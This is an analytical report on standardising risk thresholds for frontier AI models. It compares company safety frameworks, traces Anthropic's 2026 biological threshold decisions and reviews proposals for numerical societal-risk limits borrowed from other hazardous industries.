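# Standard risk thresholds for AI: who could set them and what a shared method would need

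## What a risk threshold is and what standardising one would involve

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, largely decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first written policy for this in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. These policies are usually called frontier safety frameworks. They centre on thresholds, the points at which the developer must examine a model more closely, protect it better or hold it back.

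Each company sets its own thresholds, so one developer might release a model that another would hold back. Since 2024, researchers, legislators and some developers have proposed that a single body set the thresholds for everyone. The candidates include the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Other hazardous industries already work this way. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

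### Risk, capability and compute

Safety engineers define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths have the same expected loss, although some regulators, such as the Dutch nuclear authority, deliberately tolerate the large accident less than its expected loss implies. A risk threshold sets the maximum permitted likelihood for a harm of a given severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, and from compute thresholds, which concern how much computation went into training it.

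Help with a biological weapon can illustrate all three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold might prohibit releasing a model if that would add more than one in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people (these figures are only illustrative). A capability threshold might require extra safeguards once the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This wording follows a worked example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A compute threshold might apply extra duties to any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, with no reference to biology.

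The capability version already includes a probability, the "substantial chance", but it leaves out how many people would try, whether they could get access, and how well society could defend itself. Suppose a model raises each attempt's chance of success by one percentage point. If ten people a year make the attempt, the model adds 0.1 successful attacks a year. If one person makes the attempt each century, it adds 0.0001 a year. The same model adds a thousand times more risk in the first case than in the second.

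The compute figure comes from the EU's AI Act. Under *Article 51* (European Commission, text consolidated to July 2026), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The law therefore treats it as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate other models of equivalent capability or impact as posing systemic risk.

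Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can count the operations and even forecast them before training starts. Outsiders have a harder time because many developers publish too little. In a list that runs to mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI found 33 models above 10^25 operations and could not rule out another 22. It inferred the compute of some models from their benchmark scores. When the group tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations against a true figure of 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly places the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

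Even a perfect count of training compute would be a poor guide to danger. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses small dangerous models and includes large harmless ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, and adds that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general tests. The number of models above the AI Act's threshold also grows every year. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.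 Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as an initial filter, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) agrees.

### Safety levels and the if-then rule

A threshold has an effect only if reaching it requires some action. Most frameworks specify that action in an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. In the Carnegie Endowment example, a developer may deploy a model that can advise a weapon-maker only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse such requests. A developer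 that cannot do both should not deploy or keep the model. Since practical tests are easier than the real task, the commitment can include a buffer, so that the safeguards are required when a model gets near the threshold.

A safety level is a package of safeguards matched to a degree of danger. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. In this scheme, reaching a capability threshold triggers the corresponding safety level. Anthropic (2026) says it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them as models improved. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025. The deployment rules at that level mainly address chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest resources.

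Both rest on a judgement, usually unstated, about how much risk is tolerable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would keep risks "below acceptable levels". This was a risk threshold, but the policy did not give a number for it. The company dropped this commitment, along with the higher tiers, in February 2026.

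### The case for deriving one threshold from another

Koessler and colleagues want companies to set the missing numerical risk threshold but, for now, to make most of their decisions without it. They argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to harm, so a company cannot mistakenly base one on a harmless capability. Risk thresholds also allow companies to measure the harm from a cyberattack and a pathogen in the same unit, such as deaths or dollars, whereas separately chosen capability thresholds may tolerate far more risk in one field than in another. Setting a limit before the results come in also leaves a company less room to decide afterwards that the risk was acceptable.

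Nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence on who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. A company would first state how much risk is tolerable. It would then build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm, and use it to find the ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That ability would become the capability threshold, and the company would rely mainly on it when deciding whether to train or release a model.

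The claim about principle holds up, though a number can look more objective than it is. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants at a workshop it held with the UK's AI Security Institute during the 2025 AI Action Summit warned that probabilities can hide value judgements. The way an assessor groups risks also affects how much total risk a threshold allows. US rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which kept the total about the same. An AI developer that divided its risks more finely and applied the same limit to each part would be allowing itself a larger total.

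Company practice suggests the gap is real. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a framework that defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition supplies the severity half of a risk threshold, but the assessors still gave the framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because it did not explicitly link its capability thresholds to the definition.

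Later evidence has weakened the claim that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risks. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models arrive before such trials finish. Anthropic was explaining a loosening of its own policy, which gave it a reason to stress the difficulty, but it also says that it applied the stricter safeguards in the doubtful cases. Simple tests probably work well while a model is far below a threshold and stop working as it gets close. Capability thresholds are probably still easier to assess than risk thresholds, but the advantage is smallest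 when a model is near the threshold and a release decision depends on the result.

If risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release, using them to set a capability threshold instead only introduces the error earlier. Koessler and colleagues answer that risk thresholds should inform the choice of capability threshold without determining it, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design. A company might even keep a capability threshold that its estimates suggest allows too much risk, if the benefits are large or it has good reason to distrust the estimates. This is sensible for one company but a problem for a standard, because two developers could start from the same tolerable risk and arrive in good faith at different capability thresholds. Participants at the OECD workshop reported that uncertainty about risk modelling had already led to diverse approaches. Using risk estimates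 to set capability thresholds does let a company make the estimates early and expose them to criticism, away from the pressure of a launch. Some at the workshop also resisted the idea that AI is too new for numerical limits, since the nuclear industry was still new when people began discussing its own.

Koessler and colleagues favour having regulators set the limit. The harm would fall largely on outsiders, so a company that sets its own limit weighs its own gains against other people's safety. This argument is hard to dispute, but the authority to decide how much risk to tolerate does not give a regulator the ability to test a model. Koessler and colleagues accept that a regulator might have to produce its own risk estimates to check a company's.

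### Five decisions that a standard must fix

Standardising a threshold therefore means agreeing on a number and also on which harm counts, how likely that harm may be, how an assessor measures it, what safeguard follows and who declares that a model has crossed the threshold. The three kinds of threshold cover different parts of this list.

| Decision | Risk threshold | Capability threshold | EU compute threshold |
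|---|---|---|---|
| Harm counted | Stated directly, for example deaths from a biological attack | Implied by the task the model can help with | No specific harm |
| Tolerated likelihood | Stated, ideally as a number | Usually left implicit | None |
| Measurement | Risk models and expert estimates | Tests of the model | A count of training operations |
| Required safeguard | Often any that brings the risk under the limit | Often a package chosen in advance | Duties listed in the AI Act |
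| Who declares it crossed | Open | The developer, in voluntary frameworks | The count creates a presumption; the Commission can also designate |

Deciding which harms to count involves choices about time, place and cause. A twelve-month window would suit a company's business year, but building a biological weapon can take several years, and an attack after the window closed would not count. A standard must also specify a baseline, the level of risk without the model in question. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. If every developer measures only the risk its newest model adds to that from models already on the market, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps rising.

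To set the tolerated likelihood, most regulators in other industries seem to have reviewed and copied existing limits from elsewhere, and few calculated one from costs and benefits. Copying is harder for AI because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. Many industries use two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and a company must reduce risk between the two as far as is reasonably practicable. AI developers have mostly avoided numerical limits, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still found threshold definitions largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

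Measurement covers which tests are chosen, how hard testers try to draw out a model's full ability, and how much margin they leave for error. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents call for. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members run many of these tests, listed as an open question in 2025 how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

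Developers could agree on all of that and still respond differently to the same finding, because their frameworks attach different consequences to it. Ziosi and colleagues contrast Meta's thresholds, which lead to outcomes such as not releasing a model or stopping its development, with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which trigger specific safety and security standards.

Whoever decides whether a model has crossed a threshold needs access to the model and should not face consequences for saying yes. Developers have access, but under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring a threshold crossed could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that the company cited this incentive not to declare a crossing as one reason for rewriting the policy. A public authority has no launch to protect, though it may lack staff. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers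 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

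## Thresholds that companies write for themselves

Most published frameworks share a structure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most had capability thresholds, plans to protect model weights, safeguards for deployment and conditions under which the company would stop. Most also covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

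Companies assume different kinds of attacker, degrees of help and scales of harm when they set their thresholds. Biological weapons are a useful case to compare because Anthropic had to decide at least five times between June and November 2026 whether a new model had crossed its biological thresholds.

### How four companies define the biological threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The policy took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.

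The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing such weapons. Anthropic defines most of the terms in footnotes. The attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. There are perhaps a few hundred of the experts worldwide, and without the model the team would have to recruit one. The weapon is one that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

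The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels. A model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single level, which a model reaches if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale".

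In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta first listed catastrophic outcomes to prevent, including the spread of known weapons to people of low or moderate skill and the development of new biological weapons by skilled people. It then graded a model by how much it would contribute to a scenario leading to one of those outcomes.

| Threshold | Actor assumed | Degree of help | Harm | What follows | Who decides |
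|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Significant help | Catastrophe from a chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 protections or better | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Replaces a world-leading specialist | A new weapon, on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Protections of at least that strength, across more uses | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer |
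| OpenAI High | Novices with some relevant background | Meaningful help | A known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards before release and tighter security | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or no human at all | Enables the work or completes it | A highly dangerous new threat, or a biological threat made without people | Safeguards during development as well | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
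| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Uplift in set scenarios | Additional expected harm at severe scale | An approved safety argument before general release, and basic security for the weights | Internal governance councils |
| Meta high and critical | Low-skilled to highly skilled, depending on the scenario | Significant uplift (high) or uniquely enabling the attack (critical) | One of the listed catastrophes | No release (high) or a halt to development (critical) | Company leadership |

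A model might greatly help a trained microbiologist with a small budget to produce a known pathogen, but give answers too technical for a beginner to use. It would probably fall below Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High thresholds, since both assume the attacker is a beginner. It could well meet Google DeepMind's threshold, because that definition limits the attacker's resources and doesn't mention skill.

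A different model might help a team of experts create a dangerous new pathogen, though the team still relied on its own world-class designer for the hardest parts. OpenAI could class this model as Critical because experts had used it to develop something new, while Anthropic could place it below CB-2 because it had not replaced the designer.

Companies may also differ on how much harm their thresholds require. OpenAI counts thousands of deaths or grave injuries as severe harm. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. A chemical attack that killed 2,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition, but it is hard to tell whether it would meet Anthropic's.

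Companies also compare a model's help with different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and for CB-2 Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Meta reserved its critical grade for a model that would "uniquely" enable an attack, so a model could avoid that grade if a competitor's model already offered the same help.

None of these companies states how much a model must raise an attacker's chance of success before the help counts as "significant" or "meaningful". They also have to decide how to classify a model when the evidence is unclear. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, without firm evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. A company that waited for such evidence would have classed the same product lower under the same definition.

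The required responses differ as well. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a Critical model. For a model at CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. At all four companies, the decision-makers work for the developer. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgement. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

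### Anthropic's move from fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was much more specific about measurement. It set the amount of computation testers should spend on drawing out a model's abilities (1%) and the buffer to leave before a threshold (a sixfold increase in scale), and it required new tests every three months. Williams and Freund recount that it also included a promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time.

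These rules proved hard to follow. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. In one field it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it said its methods could not predict one with confidence. It judged that these problems had posed little risk to safety. The second version of the policy replaced the figures with general requirements, lengthened the testing interval to six months and stopped naming tests in advance. It also required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

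By February 2026 that case had become hard to make in at least one area. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out that it had required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), published two weeks later, changed the purpose of the company's thresholds. A table now lists two responses to each capability threshold. The first is a plan that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and the second is a recommendation for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

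The columns differ considerably for CB-2. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights will not make attackers, even well-resourced ones, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses.

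Anthropic explains the split as a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so a careful developer that paused while others continued might increase it. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

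The reasoning is plausible, but every developer can use it. If each one continues because the others would, nobody stops, even when all of them would prefer a general pause. Anthropic tries to address this with conditional promises. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, even if that requires a delay.

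Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed CB-2 but not the research threshold would not trigger them. Anthropic's third promise is that if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

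In its industry recommendations, Anthropic has also stopped using ASLs to prescribe future safeguards. It still uses the levels to describe existing protections, but it found lists of specific controls "overly rigid" for models that did not yet exist. It now recommends that a developer argue that its system is safe, and it specifies what the developer must show and which attackers it must consider. For CB-1, those attackers are individuals and relatively small teams. The argument would probably need evidence that people cannot reliably bypass the model's restrictions, along with precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights.

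Unlike a list, arguments can adapt to new models and safeguards. But they are harder to compare, and Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be "very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are good enough. If governments take on this role, Anthropic wants them to align their standards of evidence so that countries do not compete by lowering those standards. Until then, standards organisations or auditors could review the arguments under voluntary schemes. Anthropic has also proposed a federal bill in the United States.

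Some critics saw the rewrite as a weaker commitment. In TIME's report, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that alerted people to it. Anthropic replies that a pause by one company might not make the world safer, and that the new policy gives outsiders more to examine. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses its models' overall risk and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. After readers questioned the policy's wording, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified in April that the company might still pause in cases the policy does not list.

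The critics are right that a promise to pause if safeguards are inadequate constrains a company more than a statement that it would strongly consider pausing. But Anthropic is also right that the new documents expose its reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of the first Risk Report, found that Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work. The company's conclusion about AI research therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Under the old policy, an outsider might not have learned how thin that evidence was.

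However, such outside reviews are mostly optional. Anthropic must commission one when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the report omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic has no such duty for a model that crosses only a biological threshold, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review.

### The biological decisions of 2026

Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026, shortly before the threshold began to matter. The old version covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new version covers only models that can replace a rare expert, but the harm need only be comparable with that of COVID-19. Anthropic called this a clarification, not a substantive change, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*,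 an entry in a public record of changes to company terms.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most of the company's safety documents, objected that the new text looks only at whether a model substitutes for scarce experts and ignores other ways it might help create a new weapon. The objection seems right about the degree of help. But the lower bar for harm makes the threshold easier to cross, so it is unclear whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross overall.

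The difference soon mattered. In June, Anthropic published *Claude Fable 5*, the system card (a developer's report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a model's release) for a model it sells in two forms. Fable has strong restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to vetted users. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, though much less clearly than earlier models had. It also wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

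That finding comes close to the wording Anthropic had replaced a few weeks earlier. Under the April version, the main remaining question would have been whether the resulting weapons could be far worse than COVID-19. Under the May version, Anthropic could acknowledge a significant increase in what dangerous people could do and still place the model below the threshold.

The later decisions followed the same pattern. In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In September it published system cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. It treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, for which the policy calls for at least ASL-3 protections. It treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, a judgement that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as held "with some uncertainty".

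In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the system card's evidence. Participants used the model in two research scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare earths. Graders scored the teams' reports and estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

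Sixteen hours is about two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work roughly seven times faster. But CB-2 concerns expertise, where the model did much worse. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of novelty and of which technical details mattered.

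Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below the threshold, but criticised the method. Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the scores go up a little with each model, and the company then decides based on what Mowshowitz calls "vibes". Mowshowitz asked what score would have counted as crossing CB-2, and doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a step change, which could happen if, for example, somebody found a way round the errors of judgement that currently hold these models back.

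This is a serious weakness for a threshold that depends on replacing an expert. The published scores measure time saved and the quality of reports, and there is no agreed way to convert either into a number of experts replaced. The model's effective ability could also rise after testing and release if better prompts or tools corrected its poor judgement. Still, the low feasibility scores are evidence that Mythos 5.2 could not yet do the work of a leading specialist, and Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion as Anthropic.

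MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raised a related concern about the September decision. Anthropic's case rested mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and found that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May. Exercises with people may well measure a model's judgement better than automated tests, but they take time. Their results also depend on whom the company recruits and how well those people use the model, so another developer could run a similar exercise with different experts and get a different answer.

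*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay about the Mythos 5 decision, proposes adding steps between the thresholds. It argues that a company should commit in advance to what partial evidence would trigger extra protection. The company would then have less room to reinterpret awkward results, and outsiders could follow its decisions more easily. Someone would still have to judge whether the evidence had reached each step.

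Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but it launched the restricted version, Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The block, which Anthropic later adjusted, gave the public more protection than the CB-2 verdict alone might suggest. Under a common threshold, a competitor that reached the same verdict would have no reason to add the same block unless the standard required it.

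A correct classification also does little good if the safeguards are not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the company's August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and the company knows more about them, which limits the danger, but the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic's own policy requires the Risk Report. The policy also provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements about risk were correct.

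## The 2024 proposal for numerical thresholds set by a public or industry body

In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed putting numbers on the thresholds in Anthropic's first policy, which was then six months old. They compared the policy with guidance that the UK's DSIT had issued in October 2023. The guidance asked companies to say which findings about a model would trigger which precautions, and to define those triggers clearly enough to use.

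They thought Anthropic had linked its triggers to precautions well but left the triggers vague. A model reached ASL-3 if it caused a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse. Under the draft threshold, ASL-4 applied once AI models had become the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. Experts could agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether it met either description.

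Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted companies to set numerical limits straight away, using figures from industries that already regulate rare disasters. They also wanted DSIT, NIST or the Frontier Model Forum to commit to a work plan for developing standard operationalisations, which would eventually replace the companies' own. Common definitions would make it easier for different evaluators to agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Shared standards also matter because a strict limit at one company may achieve little if its competitors ignore it.

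They did not say which of the three bodies should lead or what its plan should contain. The closest they came was a template under which companies would name the most worrying kinds of misuse, publish an assessment of each by a fixed date and schedule assessments of the rest for later. They also proposed that companies tell the government when a model crosses a threshold, and that outside auditors verify test results from ASL-3 upwards. Anthropic had planned external audits only from ASL-4.

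### Limits on events with many deaths

The proposed figures are tolerances for societal risk, the risk that a single event kills many people. Regulators usually set these tolerances separately from limits on individual risk, which is one person's yearly chance of dying from a hazard. A chemical plant might pose a tiny risk to each of its neighbours, yet an accident there could kill a thousand of them at once. Governments are often stricter about such events, partly because a disaster of that size is usually a sign of a serious safety failure.

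Regulators commonly draw a societal limit as a line on a chart called an F-N curve. N is a number of deaths, and F is the allowed yearly frequency of events that kill at least N people. The chart has logarithmic axes, so on a line with a slope of −1, an event with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. On a line with a slope of −2, which the Netherlands uses, it must be a hundred times rarer.

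Anderson-Samways and colleagues took their figures from a 2016 survey of risk limits around the world, which Stephanie Flamberg and others carried out for the US pipeline industry. For events with 1,000 or more deaths, the highest frequency that regulators would tolerate ranged from 10^-4 a year (once in 10,000 years) to 10^-10 a year (once in ten billion years). Many regulators also set a lower limit, generally 100 times stricter, below which a risk counts as "broadly acceptable".

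The table gives the upper limit at 1,000 deaths under several rules. *General Knowledge* (Rose, Flamberg and colleagues, 2016), a presentation of the survey, describes the British and Brazilian rules. The US figure is a recommendation from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020). The Swiss figure comes from Koessler and colleagues, and the Czech figure comes from the IAPS report.

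| Rule | A point on the line | Slope | Limit at 1,000 deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, cluster of industrial sites | 500 deaths once in 5,000 years | −1 | 10^-4 |
| UK, single site | 50 deaths once in 5,000 years | −1 | 10^-5 |
| São Paulo, Brazil | 10 deaths once in 10,000 years | −1 | 10^-6 |
| US recommendation for natural gas carried by rail | 1 death once in 1,000 years | −1 | 10^-6 |
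| Rio de Janeiro, Brazil | 100 deaths once in 100,000 years | −1.5 | 3 × 10^-7 |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | | | 10^-9 |
| Czech Republic, hazardous facilities | | | 10^-10 |

Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested that a company set its ASL-4 threshold between 10^-4 and 10^-10, and its ASL-3 threshold two orders of magnitude below that. If the company chose 10^-4, a model would reach ASL-4 when, without safeguards, it would cause more than one catastrophe in 10,000 years, and ASL-3 when it would cause more than one in a million years. The limits would be lower for bigger disasters. With a slope of −1, the same company would allow an event that killed a million people only once in ten million years.

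The web summary, IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, states the suggestion more loosely, placing ASL-4 in the "maximum" range and ASL-3 in the "broadly acceptable" range. Because these ranges overlap, a company could follow the summary and set ASL-4 at 10^-8 and ASL-3 at 10^-6, so its models would need the stronger safeguards before the weaker ones. The full report avoids this by defining ASL-3 relative to ASL-4.

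### What Anthropic's draft rule would have allowed

Anderson-Samways and colleagues use biological weapons to show how far Anthropic's draft was from these limits. They read "primary source of risk" to mean that the risk from AI misuse had grown to equal the risk from all other sources, which they put at about 10^-2 a year, or one biological catastrophe a century. Under the draft rule, AI could therefore add almost another 10^-2 a year before ASL-4 applied. That is about 100 times the most lenient limit in the survey, 10^-4 a year, and about 100 million times the Czech limit.

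The baseline comes from Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), who found in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* 18 recorded or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, or about one every five years. They halved the rate to 10% a year because many of these uses occurred during wars between great powers, which are rare. They put the chance of a disaster with thousands to tens of thousands of deaths at 1% a year. Their evidence on disasters of this size was a Japanese attack in China that caused an estimated 30,000 deaths, and an anthrax epidemic of disputed origin with more than 17,000 human cases. They called the true rate of attacks highly uncertain.

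Their data on terrorism can produce quite different baselines. They cite research suggesting that an attack that kills 1,000 people is about 30 times less likely than one that kills a single person. They assume one attack a year, which implies about a 3% chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000. However, only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents they cite from 1972 to 2014 killed anyone. Counting only fatal attacks lowers the estimate to about 0.08% a year, roughly 40 times less.

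With that lowest figure, Anthropic's draft would have allowed about eight times the most lenient limit, not 100 times. The size of the excess therefore depends heavily on the figure used, but the conclusion that the draft exceeded the limit is less sensitive to it. The draft rule would meet even the British limit only if biological catastrophes without AI happened less than once every 10,000 years.

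The two numbers may also not be comparable, because the baseline covers the whole world and the British limit covers one cluster of industrial sites. A country with ten such clusters could have ten times the risk without breaking the rule. The comparison works if an AI model is like one hazardous installation with its own limit, but if a model is more like an entire industry, the factor of 100 overstates how lenient Anthropic was.

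### Why the limit should be absolute

Anthropic's draft used a relative threshold, which compared the risk from AI with the non-AI risk. Anderson-Samways and colleagues preferred an absolute threshold, which limits the amount of risk that AI adds. They pointed out that a relative threshold changes whenever the non-AI risk does. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, AI would have to add another 10% before ASL-4 applied. If better biosecurity reduced the non-AI risk, a model could reach ASL-4 without becoming more dangerous.

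A relative threshold also gives companies a reason to pick whichever baseline suits them. A company that wanted to avoid ASL-4 could cite a study with a high estimate of the non-AI risk and argue that its model posed less risk than that. Koessler and colleagues also favour measuring absolute increases in risk, and note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in those from shark attacks.

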